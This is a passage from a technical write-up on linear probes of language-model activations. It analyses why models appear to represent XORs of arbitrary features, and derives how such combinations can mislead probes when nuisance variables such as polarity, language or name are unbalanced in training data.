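The XOR direction was much less salient than the directions for the features. Marks ran a principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. The presence of "not" appeared along the first component and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. A direction with little variation can still support an accurate probe. If the two classes of the XOR lie one unit apart and the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the midpoint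 is five standard deviations from either class average. A probe that uses this direction then makes almost no errors, even if the name moves the activations by ten units along another direction.

To test whether training was responsible, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices. This destroys what the model has learned but preserves many of the weights' statistical properties.

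| Feature | Trained model | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" or "Bob" | readable | readable |
| "not" | readable | readable |
| XOR of the name and "not" | almost perfect | no better than the 75% rule |
| Truth of the statement | readable | not readable |

After the shuffling, probes can recover the name and "not" because each word still enters the network as the same vector every time it appears. They do not recover the XOR of the two, so the almost perfect XOR probes on the trained model depend on something the model learned.

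Marks's features were mostly single words, which a model may treat differently from more abstract properties. In the comments he reported a larger version with 10,000 inputs, which he ran mainly to check that the accuracies far below 50% in the shuffled model had come from the small dataset. He added that a more thorough test would need features that a probe can clearly read and that do not depend on single words.

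### Weaker results on other models

In an experiment with an internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, probes reached at most 75% on the XOR of name and sentiment. Sentiment is a property of a whole review. The difference from Marks's result may mean that models represent XORs mainly for features that are very easy to read.

Another commenter predicted this, proposing that a model combines its most salient features with many others but does not do so with less salient ones. This would explain Marks's results if, as the commenter guessed, all of his features were among the 50 or so most salient for his inputs. Marks doubted that truth would be in the top 50 for a statement about a city, but he thought it might be in a somewhat larger group.

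The result for Pythia-70m fell in between, with probes exceeding 75% accuracy only in the last layer at one point in training. If linear representations of XORs arose automatically in any language model, they should appear more widely. But Pythia-70m has only 70 million parameters, so this result is weak evidence about larger models.

These tests cover three language models, one of which the commenter did not identify, and the only clear positive result comes from LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. Two later papers that try to explain Marks's result, by Hänni and colleagues in 2024 and by Newgas in 2025, use mathematical constructions and small artificial networks and do not test newer language models. It is still an open question whether the much larger models of 2026 represent XORs of unrelated features, but anyone with access to their activations could easily test this.

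### XORs by chance

XORs might arise without any purpose, because a neural network has many nonlinear units and some of them will respond to combinations. Most theoretical work uses the ReLU, a function that passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a layer of ReLU neurons that receives two features, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let every neuron multiply each feature by a weight chosen at random from +1 and −1. The average outputs are:

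| Neurons | Neither feature present | Only one present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights have the same sign | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| The weights have opposite signs | 0 | ½ | 0 |

When both features are present, opposite weights cancel and the neurons in the second row output zero. The average output of these neurons is therefore half the XOR, so a probe can recover the XOR even though nobody designed the layer to compute it. The difference between the rows is the AND of the two features.

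Real layers handle many features at once, and the other features interfere with reading out any one pair. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that if only a few features are present in any one input, a linear readout from a wide random layer can recover the AND of every pair of features to within an error ε. For each pair, the readout adds up the neurons whose weights on the two features agree in sign and subtracts those whose weights disagree. The interference averages out over the neurons, so the number needed grows only as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The XOR equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2(*x*₁ AND *x*₂), so it can also be read out linearly if the individual features can.

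One reason Marks gave for his surprise was that if a model computes the XOR of any two features, it can also combine those XORs with further features, so that *N* features turn into roughly 2^*N* combinations, each needing its own share of the model's capacity. But a layer can compute more features than it has neurons, which *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines as computing in superposition. In the random layer, the same neurons produce all the pairwise combinations, and the model doesn't set aside any capacity for them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's result, and warn that a probe may detect a concept that the network never uses later.

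In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of input features. The networks typically had 100 input features, of which three were present at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Each neuron took input from every feature, with weights of about 0.1 or −0.25 in no apparent order, and contributed to the output for every pair. The readout weights followed a similar pattern when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. Newgas suggests these results may mean that a linear readout can recover any yes/no combination of sparse features, with some error, if the model stores the features in sufficiently random directions.

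The XOR of two features could also be read from the trained networks, but the signal was faint. By Newgas's calculation, the largest total weight on any group of neurons is about 13 for an XOR and 4 for a single feature. The method also depends on sparsity. With ten or more of the 100 features present at once, training tended to produce cruder solutions, including some that just added the two inputs, which cannot express an XOR. Nobody knows how many features are present at once in a typical language model, and Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse.

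Two experiments suggest that chance is not the whole explanation. In Marks's shuffled model, no XOR was readable beyond the 75% rule. Fabien Roger passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers, each adding its output to its input as in a language model. XORs of the inputs were not readable afterwards unless he made the lists highly redundant by joining many copies of a shorter list. Roger noted that language models often store information redundantly, but perhaps not to the extent his test required.

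Redundancy probably matters because it gives each feature a larger share of a neuron's input. If a neuron adds up 1,000 independent features, each accounts for a thousandth of the variation and hardly affects how the neuron treats the others. With ten features in 100 copies each, every feature accounts for a tenth. Roger's lists also break the theorem's assumption, since every feature is active in every input. The results can therefore all be correct. A wide random layer makes XORs readable when few features are present or when the features are redundant, and the shuffled LLaMA-2-13B may not have met either condition. The shuffled model may also have contained an XOR direction too faint for a probe to find with 2,400 examples. Even so, randomness alone did not produce probes close to the near-perfect ones on the trained model.

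### What random features say about probes in general

The argument from chance applies to much more than XORs. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a classical result about random features to show that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a random network, if the network is wide enough. They tested this by feeding points in a square through a fixed random transformation and then a small network, and using a probe to recover the two coordinates. The probe already did so almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide, so its accuracy could not distinguish an untrained network from a trained one.

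They therefore propose also predicting the activations from the property and measuring how much of their variation it explains. At a width of 1,024, the two coordinates explained 99% of the variation in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, and 78% in one trained without the penalty. In untrained networks, the share levelled off at around 20%. So a probe can be accurate whether the representation is built around the property or the property is only a minor by-product.

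At realistic sizes, ordinary probes also did better on trained models. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3-B/16, an image model with 768 activations, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probes explained 88% of the variation in position for the trained model and 33% for an untrained copy. A better-tuned probe raised the untrained figure to 66%, which still left a clear gap. In the reverse direction, the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. As in Marks's findings, the untrained network did worse than the trained one, and the property accounted for only a small part of the activations. But the trained encoders in the study are all vision models, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

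A useful test would be to measure how much of the variation in LLaMA-2-13B's activations the XOR of "Alice" and "not" explains. If it explains a tiny share while each word explains a large one, the model is very unlikely to be organised around such combinations. Marks's principal components suggest that this is the case. But even a by-product that explains little variation can mislead a probe, because in a marginally balanced dataset it may be the only direction that correlates with the label.

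### Interference between features

A commenter called Hoagy proposed that the model never computes the XOR as such. Instead, it computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other one is present. Suppose that feature A adds the vector **v** to the activations when B is absent, and **v** + **d** when B is present, while B adds **w**. Then

**h** = *x*₁**v** + *x*₂**w** + *x*₁*x*₂**d** + noise

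Switching from 0/1 to ±1 coding turns the last term into ¼(1 + *z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂)**d**, so the activations contain the product term ¼*z*₁*z*₂**d**. Even a small systematic difference is enough if a probe can tell it from the noise.

Hoagy suggested how such differences could arise. Attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, each have a limited amount of attention to distribute. If one head helps to carry both A and B, it carries less of A when some of its attention goes to B. Something similar could happen with neurons that help compute both features and come closer to their maximum output when both are present. Hoagy expects models to tolerate such imprecision because it lets them fit more computation into the same number of layers.

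This account predicts faint XOR directions in any model that computes many features with shared parts, and stronger ones where the model is under more pressure to share parts. It fits the shuffled control, because a shuffled model has no learned circuits to interfere with each other. Hoagy proposed training a small model on an artificial task with several features and no use for their XORs, then checking whether the XORs become easier to read as the number of features grows. Another option is to build a network by hand that computes several features with shared parts, so that training could not explain its XORs. The Pythia-70m result only weakly supports Hoagy's expectation of some interference in small models.

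Marks favoured a related explanation, though without much enthusiasm. Some combinations are useful for a model to compute, such as "the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan", which picks out one person. Few people would expect a model to compute a separate feature for "Alice" together with "not". But it may compute many useful features that each correlate slightly with that combination, beyond their correlation with either word, and a probe could add up these weak signals. Such signals would be missing from a shuffled model, as Marks observed. However, near-perfect accuracy would require either very many features with the right correlations or a few with almost no noise, and Marks found both unlikely for two arbitrary words.

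### XORs as something useful

Shah thought that models represent some XORs because their computations require them. Logical operations on yes/no features are useful in many computations, so training could favour computing them routinely. He gave negation as an example. To work out what a "not" changes, a model may have to combine it with another feature. A model that combined negation with every feature, and then used only some of the results, would produce data like Marks's, including the XOR with "Alice".

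Marks replied that this can't be the full explanation, because the XOR of "true" and "banana" has no use in predicting text. For usefulness to explain the XORs, the model would have to compute many of them indiscriminately, before it is clear which it will need. Another commenter found that quite natural, because a language model's early layers process each text before the task is clear. It could therefore help to compute many combinations at once and have later layers select among them.

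This version makes predictions that the other explanations do not. If the XORs exist as raw material for learning, a model that already predicts its training text almost perfectly should drop those it never uses. So should a model trained to be sparse, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Deleting the unused XORs should also make a model worse at learning new tasks from examples in its prompt. The discussion includes none of these tests, but they would be worth running because the explanations based on interference and chance give no reason to expect a loss in learning ability.

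Shah regards the explanations as compatible, since models may represent some XORs because they are useful and others by accident. Under either explanation, he expects single features to be more salient than their XORs. Accidental XORs would be weak, and training would devote more of the model's resources to features that reduce its errors more. Marks's principal components are consistent with this expectation but do not distinguish between the two reasons for it.

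### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists had found the same geometry in monkeys. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, and found single neurons that responded to mixtures of several aspects of a task. *Linear* mixing, where a neuron adds up its responses to each aspect, doesn't let a later neuron draw any new distinctions, but *nonlinear* mixing, where the response to one aspect depends on another, does. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that nonlinear mixing raises the number of dimensions in which the population represents the task, and that the number of distinctions a linear classifier can draw grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

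A matching task shows why this helps. Suppose picture A goes with A′ and picture B with B′, and the animal must tell correct pairs from incorrect ones. The correct pairs are at opposite corners of a square, so a neuron that only adds up its inputs cannot separate them from the incorrect pairs. Adding a third neuron, whose preference between A′ and B′ depends on which picture came first, makes this possible, just as a third direction lets a probe read an XOR.

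Simple models in which neurons receive fixed random inputs produce mixed selectivity. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports a simulation of a network of this general kind in which 99.9% of 1,000 neurons showed it. But in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that random inputs only partly explained recordings from monkeys. The match improved when they rewired the random network with a rule inspired by how connections between neurons strengthen with use. These results closely parallel those from Marks's shuffled model, since randomness accounts for some mixing and learning seems to add more.

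There is also evidence that mixing features is useful. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, animals had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to know where the reward was, which is an XOR. Neurons that carried this information were spread across the posterior cortex in varying proportions. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing also makes neural codes more reliable, so brains should use it even when no task requires the combination, and examines monkey recordings in which the two features were unrelated. If the same applied to language models, it could explain why they would mix "true" with "banana". Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found more neurons of this kind in a part of the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex. Brains differ from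 language models in too many ways for these results to show what a given model does, but they make the finding on LLaMA-2-13B less strange than Marks first thought.

### XORs of three or more features

Two-way balance is enough to protect a probe if the activations contain products of two nuisance variables but no larger products, so it matters whether models also represent XORs of three features. Shah expects three-way XORs to be rarer or weaker than pairwise ones. If XORs arise by accident, each additional feature makes them less likely or weaker. If they arise because they are useful, three-way XORs should be rarer because combinations of three arbitrary features are useful much less often than pairs. On either view, a model with *N* features would represent about *N*²/2 pairwise XORs but few of the roughly 2^*N* larger combinations.

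A short calculation supports the first half of this. Let a neuron's output be *g*(*u* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃), where *g* is a smooth nonlinear function, *u* is the neuron's other inputs, and the weights are small. In the Taylor expansion of *g*, the coefficient of *z*₁*z*₂ is about *w*₁*w*₂*g*″(*u*), and the coefficient of *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ is about *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃*g*‴(*u*). Each extra feature multiplies the term by another small weight. Newgas reports a similar trend for the small networks, where a probe can in principle recover combinations of three inputs by dividing the neurons into eight groups, but the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

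Marks objected to the argument from usefulness. The pairwise XORs in his experiments already looked useless, so uselessness cannot explain why a model would stop at pairs. A model that combines features indiscriminately would need some way to distinguish basic features from XORs, or it would combine the XORs too. Shah answered that the model doesn't need to distinguish them if the XORs are weaker, because combining weak features produces even weaker ones.

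The fading should not apply to combinations that carry meaning. A model may represent the XOR of three features quite strongly if computing it is useful, as it plausibly is for truth and negation. For arbitrary nuisance variables such as topic, name and length, Shah's reasoning suggests that two-way balance removes most of the leftover signal. This is an expectation about models in general, but a dataset builder can test it on a specific model by training a probe for a three-way XOR.

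## How far a probe comes to rely on a combination

A probe may ignore an XOR that the language model represents. How much weight the probe gives the XOR depends on how well the XOR predicts the label in the training data, and on how clearly the activations represent the XOR and the label. A probe with only two inputs is enough to work out how these quantities interact, and it helps explain why many probes work better on new kinds of text than Marks's findings would suggest.

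### A probe with two inputs

Suppose that one activation coordinate carries the label *y* and another carries a combination *c*, also coded +1 or −1:

*h*₁ = α*y* + noise

*h*₂ = β*c* + noise

The strengths α and β measure how far the label and the combination move the activations. The noise in the two coordinates is independent, with variance σ² in each. Both *y* and *c* have mean zero, and ρ is their correlation in the training data. We can leave out any coordinate that is uncorrelated with these two coordinates and with the label, because a least-squares probe gives it no weight.

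The weights that minimise the average squared error solve two equations:

(α² + σ²)*w*₁ + αβρ*w*₂ = α

αβρ*w*₁ + (β² + σ²)*w*₂ = βρ

The left-hand sides contain the variances of the coordinates and their covariance, and the right-hand sides contain each coordinate's covariance with the label. Solving them gives the weight on the combination relative to the weight on the label:

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = σ²βρ / (α[σ² + β²(1 − ρ²)])

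If ρ is zero, the combination gets no weight, however salient it is. This is why balancing a combination works.

The σ² in the numerator is the noise on the label's coordinate, and the σ² in the denominator is the noise on the combination's coordinate. A probe therefore uses the combination to compensate for noise on the label's coordinate. If that coordinate had no noise, *h*₁ alone would predict the label perfectly and *w*₂ would be zero for any ρ below 1.

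The term 1 − ρ² is the share of the combination's variance that the label does not account for. When ρ is small, nearly all the variation in *h*₂ is unrelated to the label, so putting weight on it adds error to the score.

Each feature moves the score by its weight times its strength, so the combination's influence relative to the label's is *w*₂β / (*w*₁α). This ratio is inversely proportional to α², so doubling the strength of the label signal cuts it to a quarter. A stronger combination raises the ratio, but only up to a limit if ρ is below 1. With α = σ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, the ratio stays below 0.48.

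### From a 70/30 split to a constant nuisance variable

The damage is easiest to compare when α = β = σ = 1. A probe that used only *h*₁ would classify 84% of statements correctly, because noise pushes the other 16% across zero.

The XOR of topic and polarity has a correlation of 0.4 with truth in the 400 statements, so the formula gives it a relative weight of 0.4/1.84, or about 0.22. The score is *h*₁ + 0.22*h*₂, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 1.02. True statements have an average score of 1.22 if the XOR agrees with the label and 0.78 if it disagrees. These averages are 1.19 and 0.76 standard deviations above zero, which gives accuracies of 88% and 78%.

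The same calculation gives these figures for other values of ρ. The last column is the accuracy on new texts with the same mix as the training data.

| ρ | Relative weight on the combination | Accuracy where it agrees with the label | Accuracy where it disagrees | Accuracy on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 88% | 78% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 91% | 64% | 89% |
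| 1 | 1 | 92% | 50% | 92% |

The third row corresponds to the dataset with 360 affirmative and 40 negated statements. Because of this imbalance, the product of truth and polarity has a correlation of 0.8 with truth. A probe that can read this product classifies 91% of the affirmative statements correctly but only 64% of the negated ones.

The bottom row shows the result of removing the last 40 negated statements. Polarity is now constant, so the product is identical to the label, and the probe gives both coordinates the same weight. On negated statements the two contributions cancel, and the probe does no better than chance.

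The last column rises as the probe gets worse on texts where the combination misleads it. Anyone who chose between these probes by accuracy on held-out data from the same source would pick the one that relies most on the combination.

Adding a few texts with the other value of the nuisance variable does not fully restore accuracy on such texts. If 5% of the training statements are negated, ρ is 0.9 and accuracy on negated statements is 58%. Accuracy rises to 75% when 25% are negated, and returns to 84% only with an even split.

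Difference-of-means probes rely on combinations more heavily than least-squares probes do when ρ lies between 0 and 1. Their weights are α and βρ, so the relative weight on the combination is βρ/α, which is larger than the least-squares figure. At ρ = 0.4, a difference-of-means probe correctly classifies 90% of the texts where the combination agrees with the label and 71% of those where it disagrees. At ρ = 0.8, the figures are 92% and 56%. Logistic regression has the same optimal direction as least squares when ρ is 0 or 1, and its direction should be close to the least-squares one for values in between, as long as the signals and the noise are of similar size.

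Marks suggested that a well-known probing dataset contains a strong correlation of this kind. The texts in the original experiments on contrast-consistent search included film reviews followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative, and the label was whether the claim was correct. The word "great" appears in as many correct texts as incorrect ones, because every review comes with both claims. The word "positive" is also uninformative if half of the reviews are favourable. But when the review contains "great" and the claim says "positive", the claim is usually correct. The product of these two features correlates with the label as strongly as "great" correlates with a favourable review, which could be substantial. Marks had always found it hard to believe that the small models in those experiments understood the texts, and thought that XORs of single words might explain why the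 probes worked anyway. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

### Why Marks expected probes to fail

The bottom row of the table shows Marks's argument for why linear probes should not generalise at all. Suppose a model represents a feature *a*, another feature *b*, and their XOR, all equally strongly and in perpendicular directions. If *b* is absent from every training text, then *a* and the XOR have the same value in every training text, and logistic regression finds a direction halfway between them. On texts where *b* is present, the XOR has the opposite value from *a*, and accuracy falls to 50%.

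Researchers often find that probes carry over to new data, and that accuracy tends to decline gradually as the data become less similar. This conflicts with the argument, which applies to any feature that differs systematically between the training and test data. If the argument held, a sentiment probe trained on film reviews would fail completely on product reviews, because "is about a film" was constant in training.

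Marks's own experiment provided a counterexample. A truth probe trained only on the lines that began with "Alice:" did fine on the lines that began with "Bob:", although the XORs Marks tested in the same activations were almost perfectly readable. The formula allows both findings. At ρ = 1 the relative weight is β/α, so we can use α and β as the weights. After the name changes, true statements have an average score of α² − β², and the noise has a standard deviation of σ√(α² + β²). The following figures assume that β is three times σ, which is enough for a probe to read the XOR with 99.9% accuracy.

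| Strength of the truth signal (α/σ) | Accuracy of the truth probe after the name changes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.7% |
| 6 | over 99.9% |

So the XOR of truth and name can be easy to read and still do almost no harm, as long as truth is somewhat more salient. Marks's principal components give some support for this, because the XOR of name and "not" was less salient than either word. But the transfer from "Alice" to "Bob" depends on the XOR of truth and name, for which Marks gave no comparable measurement.

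In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Shah proposed two ways greater salience could keep a probe accurate after the flip. If the feature is twice as salient as the XOR, training might find a direction almost entirely along the feature. Shah doubted this, and said he did not know what the theory of linear probes predicted. Alternatively, the probe might give the XOR some weight, but the feature would still outweigh it after the flip, so the probe would still classify every text correctly, with slightly less confidence.

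The calculation supports the second possibility. If the truth signal is twice as strong as the XOR, the XOR gets half as much weight as truth and moves the score a quarter as far. With α = 2 and β = σ = 1, accuracy is 99% before the flip and 91% after it. If the XOR is instead twice as strong as the truth signal, accuracy after the flip is 9%. Greater salience of truth therefore makes the probe more robust to the flip but does not remove the XOR from it, which fits Marks's view that the argument still holds to a degree.

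### Several variables changing at once

New data usually differ from the training data in more than one respect. If several nuisance variables are constant in training, the XOR of each with the label contributes to the probe's score, and these contributions add up. Suppose there are four such variables and each XOR is half as strong as the truth signal. Each XOR then moves the score a quarter as far as truth does. If all four variables change together, the XORs cancel the truth signal completely and accuracy falls to 50%, although changing any one variable alone would do little damage.

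The variables that stay the same have the opposite effect. If ten are constant in training and four of them change, the other six still agree with the label, and the average score of the true statements remains well above zero. This would explain the gradual decline that Marks described. A probe can therefore pass a test on one new kind of text partly because of what that text shares with the training data.

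Marks and Shah disagreed about whether this is a new kind of failure. Marks pointed out that a constant variable correlates with nothing, so the researcher has no reason to suspect it. By contrast, the word "China" does correlate with the label in a dataset where most statements that mention China are true. Shah replied that the label does correlate with its XOR with the constant variable, and that this is the familiar problem of a spurious correlation. He compared it to a game-playing agent that trained almost always with monsters present and kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Marks thought this agent had learned to value shields, which did correlate with a high score in training.

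In the formula, ρ is an ordinary correlation, as Shah argued. The difference between an XOR and a feature like "China" matters more when building a dataset. Adding false statements about China corrects the "China" problem, but no change to the labels breaks the link between truth and its XOR with a constant variable. That requires adding texts with the other value of the variable. Marks saw no feasible way to control for every yes/no function of the features a model represents, and thought one mostly has to hope that these directions are not too salient, which Shah expected to be the case.

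### What regularisation does

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the probe's training loss. The usual form, ridge, penalises the sum of squared weights. Newgas argues that it should favour single features over XORs, because reading out an XOR takes larger weights.

In the small networks that Newgas trained, the neurons fall into four groups by the signs of their weights on two inputs. A readout for one of the inputs puts total weights of 4, −4, 2.7 and −2.7 on the groups. A readout for the XOR requires 6.7 on each of two groups and −13.3 on a third, which contains the neurons with negative weights on both inputs. This third group typically has only about one neuron in sixteen, so the readout must put a very large weight on each of them. If we spread the readout weights evenly within each group, the sum of their squares is about twelve times as large for the XOR as for the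 single input.

This is the same as salience. A feature that moves the activations by β needs a weight of 1/β to move the score by one unit, so weak signals need large weights.

Newgas did not train a probe on one input while holding the other constant, but we can calculate what would happen from the simplified truth table for the four groups. If a difference-of-means probe for the first input is trained only on cases where the second is absent, the gap between its scores with and without the first input is 87% as large when the second is present as when it is absent. Under Marks's assumptions, the gap would be zero when the second is present.

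The calculation also shows that the second input raises the score of cases without the first by 48% of the original gap, almost to the threshold midway between the classes, mainly because the directions for the two inputs overlap. This would cause many errors even though the XOR has little influence. An AUROC computed only on cases with the second input present would not reveal these errors, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The numbers are only illustrative, since the truth table ignores interference from the other 98 inputs and nobody knows how closely language models resemble these networks.

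Newgas mentions as an exception that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, instead of their squares, could favour the XOR for some mixtures of positive and negative weights in the network. In the two-coordinate example, such a penalty has the opposite effect. If both coordinates are nearly free of noise and ρ = 1, the probe fits the labels with the smallest penalty by putting all the weight on the stronger signal, which would be Shah's first possibility.

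Ridge doesn't always work against the combination either. In the equations for the weights, it adds the same amount λ to the variance of each coordinate, so it acts like extra noise. The relative weight becomes

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = (σ² + λ)βρ / (α[σ² + λ + β²(1 − ρ²)])

If ρ = 1, the relative weight is β/α for every λ, so the penalty does not change it. If ρ lies between 0 and 1, the relative weight rises with λ. With all strengths equal to 1 and ρ = 0.4, it goes from 0.22 without a penalty to 0.28 at λ = 1, and approaches 0.4 as λ grows. Newgas's argument concerns a choice between two directions that fit the training data equally well. When the label's own direction fits better, ridge makes the probe less sensitive to that difference.

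Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a more general version of this. Their inputs consist of a core feature, which determines the label apart from some random error, and a spurious feature, which correlates with the core one. In a photograph of a boat on a blue background, the boat is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. To measure how far a trained model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label "boat". This covariance is zero on average for linear regression without a penalty, but generally nonzero with a ridge penalty.

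The result without a penalty is probably too good to apply to probes. The regression in the proof receives the core feature itself, which corresponds to a label coordinate with no noise in our formula. A language model's activations are unlikely to represent truth without noise.

Bombari and Mondelli also show that the penalty λ with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising. Tuning λ on held-out data from that source therefore leaves some reliance on the feature. Their proofs assume normally distributed inputs and a numerical label, but their experiments with coloured digits and photographs agreed with the theory.

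Probes may behave as if they had a penalty even when the researcher sets none. Bombari and Mondelli give an equation for the effective strength of the regularisation, which depends on λ and on the numbers of coordinates and training examples. When there are more coordinates than examples, the effective strength stays above zero even as λ shrinks to zero. Marks's probes had more than twice as many coordinates as training examples, but they used logistic regression, which the equation does not cover. Still, probing datasets with more coordinates than examples are common enough for this possible effect to matter.

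### Probes trained on one language, length, tone or style

The broadest test of Marks's prediction comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), a study that was not about XORs. It trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible.

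The researchers deliberately varied four properties that might confound the label: language (English, French, German or Hindi), length (about 20 to 200 words), tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable) and style (from questions to third-person statements). The two texts in each pair matched on all four, so the design aimed for joint balance over them, although later filtering may have disturbed it.

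Language coverage was uneven, with 4,862 of the texts in English. As a result, the product of stakes and "is in English" has a correlation of about 0.22 with the label. In the equal-strength example, a correlation of that size lowers accuracy on texts in other languages by about three percentage points.

McKenzie and colleagues then trained probes on a single variation, for example only the French texts or only the angry ones, and tested them on the others. The property was therefore constant in training, so ρ = 1 for its XOR with stakes. If the model represented that XOR as strongly as stakes, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. But none of the four properties significantly affected accuracy.

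This is good evidence that a probe can still work when a nuisance variable that was constant in training changes. The reason is unclear, because the researchers did not train a probe for the XOR of stakes and language, and the model may represent it faintly or not at all. The test also changed one property at a time while the other three varied in the training data, so it provides little evidence about what happens when four or five constant variables change together.

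The probes also differed from the ones in the formula. An attention probe learns one set of weights to score each token and another to set how much each score counts. Its output is the weighted average of these scores over the whole text, so a misleading token may affect it less than it would affect a probe that uses only the last token.

The most important thing that stayed constant throughout the test was the author. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test texts, and its word choice strongly indicated whether the stakes were high or low. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, even after the researchers had removed the texts that relied most on such words. "Emergency" and "crisis" indicated high stakes, and "minor" and "delightful" indicated low stakes. A probe that detects these words, or their meaning across languages, would generalize fairly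 easily from one tone or length to another.

On six outside datasets, the same kind of probe had a mean AUROC of about 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on GPT-4o's test texts. These datasets included medical records, social media posts and conversations with several turns, and their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic data. The drop could come from many previously constant variables changing at once, with each XOR having a small influence. But McKenzie and colleagues give other plausible reasons, including very short posts without context and stakes that depend on where the model is deployed. Their probe also had an ordinary single-word confound. It rated a question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency".

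As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting noticeably improved the probes. This would also follow from the formula, because such examples make the nuisance variables vary. But they teach the probe what "high-stakes" means in that setting, too. To separate the two effects, one could add examples that differ only in a nuisance variable, such as translations of texts already in the training set.

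A model can judge how much is at stake without considering language, length, tone or style, but the truth of a statement depends on its polarity. Marks's truth probes generalized well from "Alice" to "Bob" but less well from affirmative statements to negated ones.

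## Truth and negation, a worked case

The truth of a sentence like "The city of Turin is not in Italy" depends on whether the city is in the country, which we call the *match*, and whether the sentence contains "not". Turin is in Italy, so the "not" makes the sentence false. A model needs both pieces of information to judge the sentence, unlike XORs with no evident use, such as that of whether a sentence contains "Alice" and whether it contains "not". The match is also the XOR of truth and polarity. It equals truth in affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those does not distinguish the two.

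### Three variables, four kinds of sentence

Let *m* be +1 if the city and the country match and −1 if they do not. As before, *z* is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones, and *y* is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones.

| Sentence | Match *m* | Polarity *z* | Truth *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Turin is in Italy. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Turin is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
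| The city of Turin is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The city of Turin is not in Spain. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In every row *y* = *mz*. Multiplying by *z* gives *m* = *yz*, and multiplying by *m* gives *z* = *ym*, so each variable is, up to sign, the XOR of the other two. Three yes/no variables normally have eight combinations, but only these four are possible here. For example, an affirmative sentence in which the city and the country match cannot be false.

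If a dataset contains equal numbers of the four kinds of sentence, every check on two variables at a time will pass. Among the true sentences, half are negated and half have a match, and half of the matching sentences are affirmative. But any two of the variables determine the third.

This limits what a designer can balance, because joint balance requires both labels in every cell. If truth is the label and match and polarity are both nuisance variables, each cell holds only true sentences or only false ones. The designer therefore has to choose which variable is the target. For a truth probe, polarity is the nuisance variable and match is left out of the joint balancing. An even split of polarity still keeps match from predicting truth, since E[*y* · *m*] = E[*z*] = 0. For a probe that should detect whether the model associates Turin with Italy, regardless of what the sentence claims, match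 is the label and polarity is again the nuisance variable. Both probes can use the same sentences, with the labels of the negated ones reversed. A lie detector requires the first kind of probe, because the second would give the false sentence "The city of Turin is not in Italy" a high score.

A dataset of affirmative sentences can't separate truth from match, because the two are identical in it. A single kind of sentence pair can't isolate truth either, because no two of the four kinds of sentence differ in truth alone. Inserting "not" changes truth and polarity, replacing the country changes truth and match, and doing both changes polarity and match but not truth. Isolating truth requires combining different kinds of pairs so that the other differences cancel.

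### Why affirmative training fails

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that a truth classifier by Azaria and Mitchell, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark found the same for linear probes, but a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic worked on other topics. They did not settle whether the model had one truth direction or several, such as one for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

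Bürger and colleagues answered this by fitting two directions at once. They took six collections of statements, on topics such as city locations and chemical symbols, together with their negations. They then approximated the activations of each statement as

**h** ≈ **μ** + *y***g** + *yz***q**

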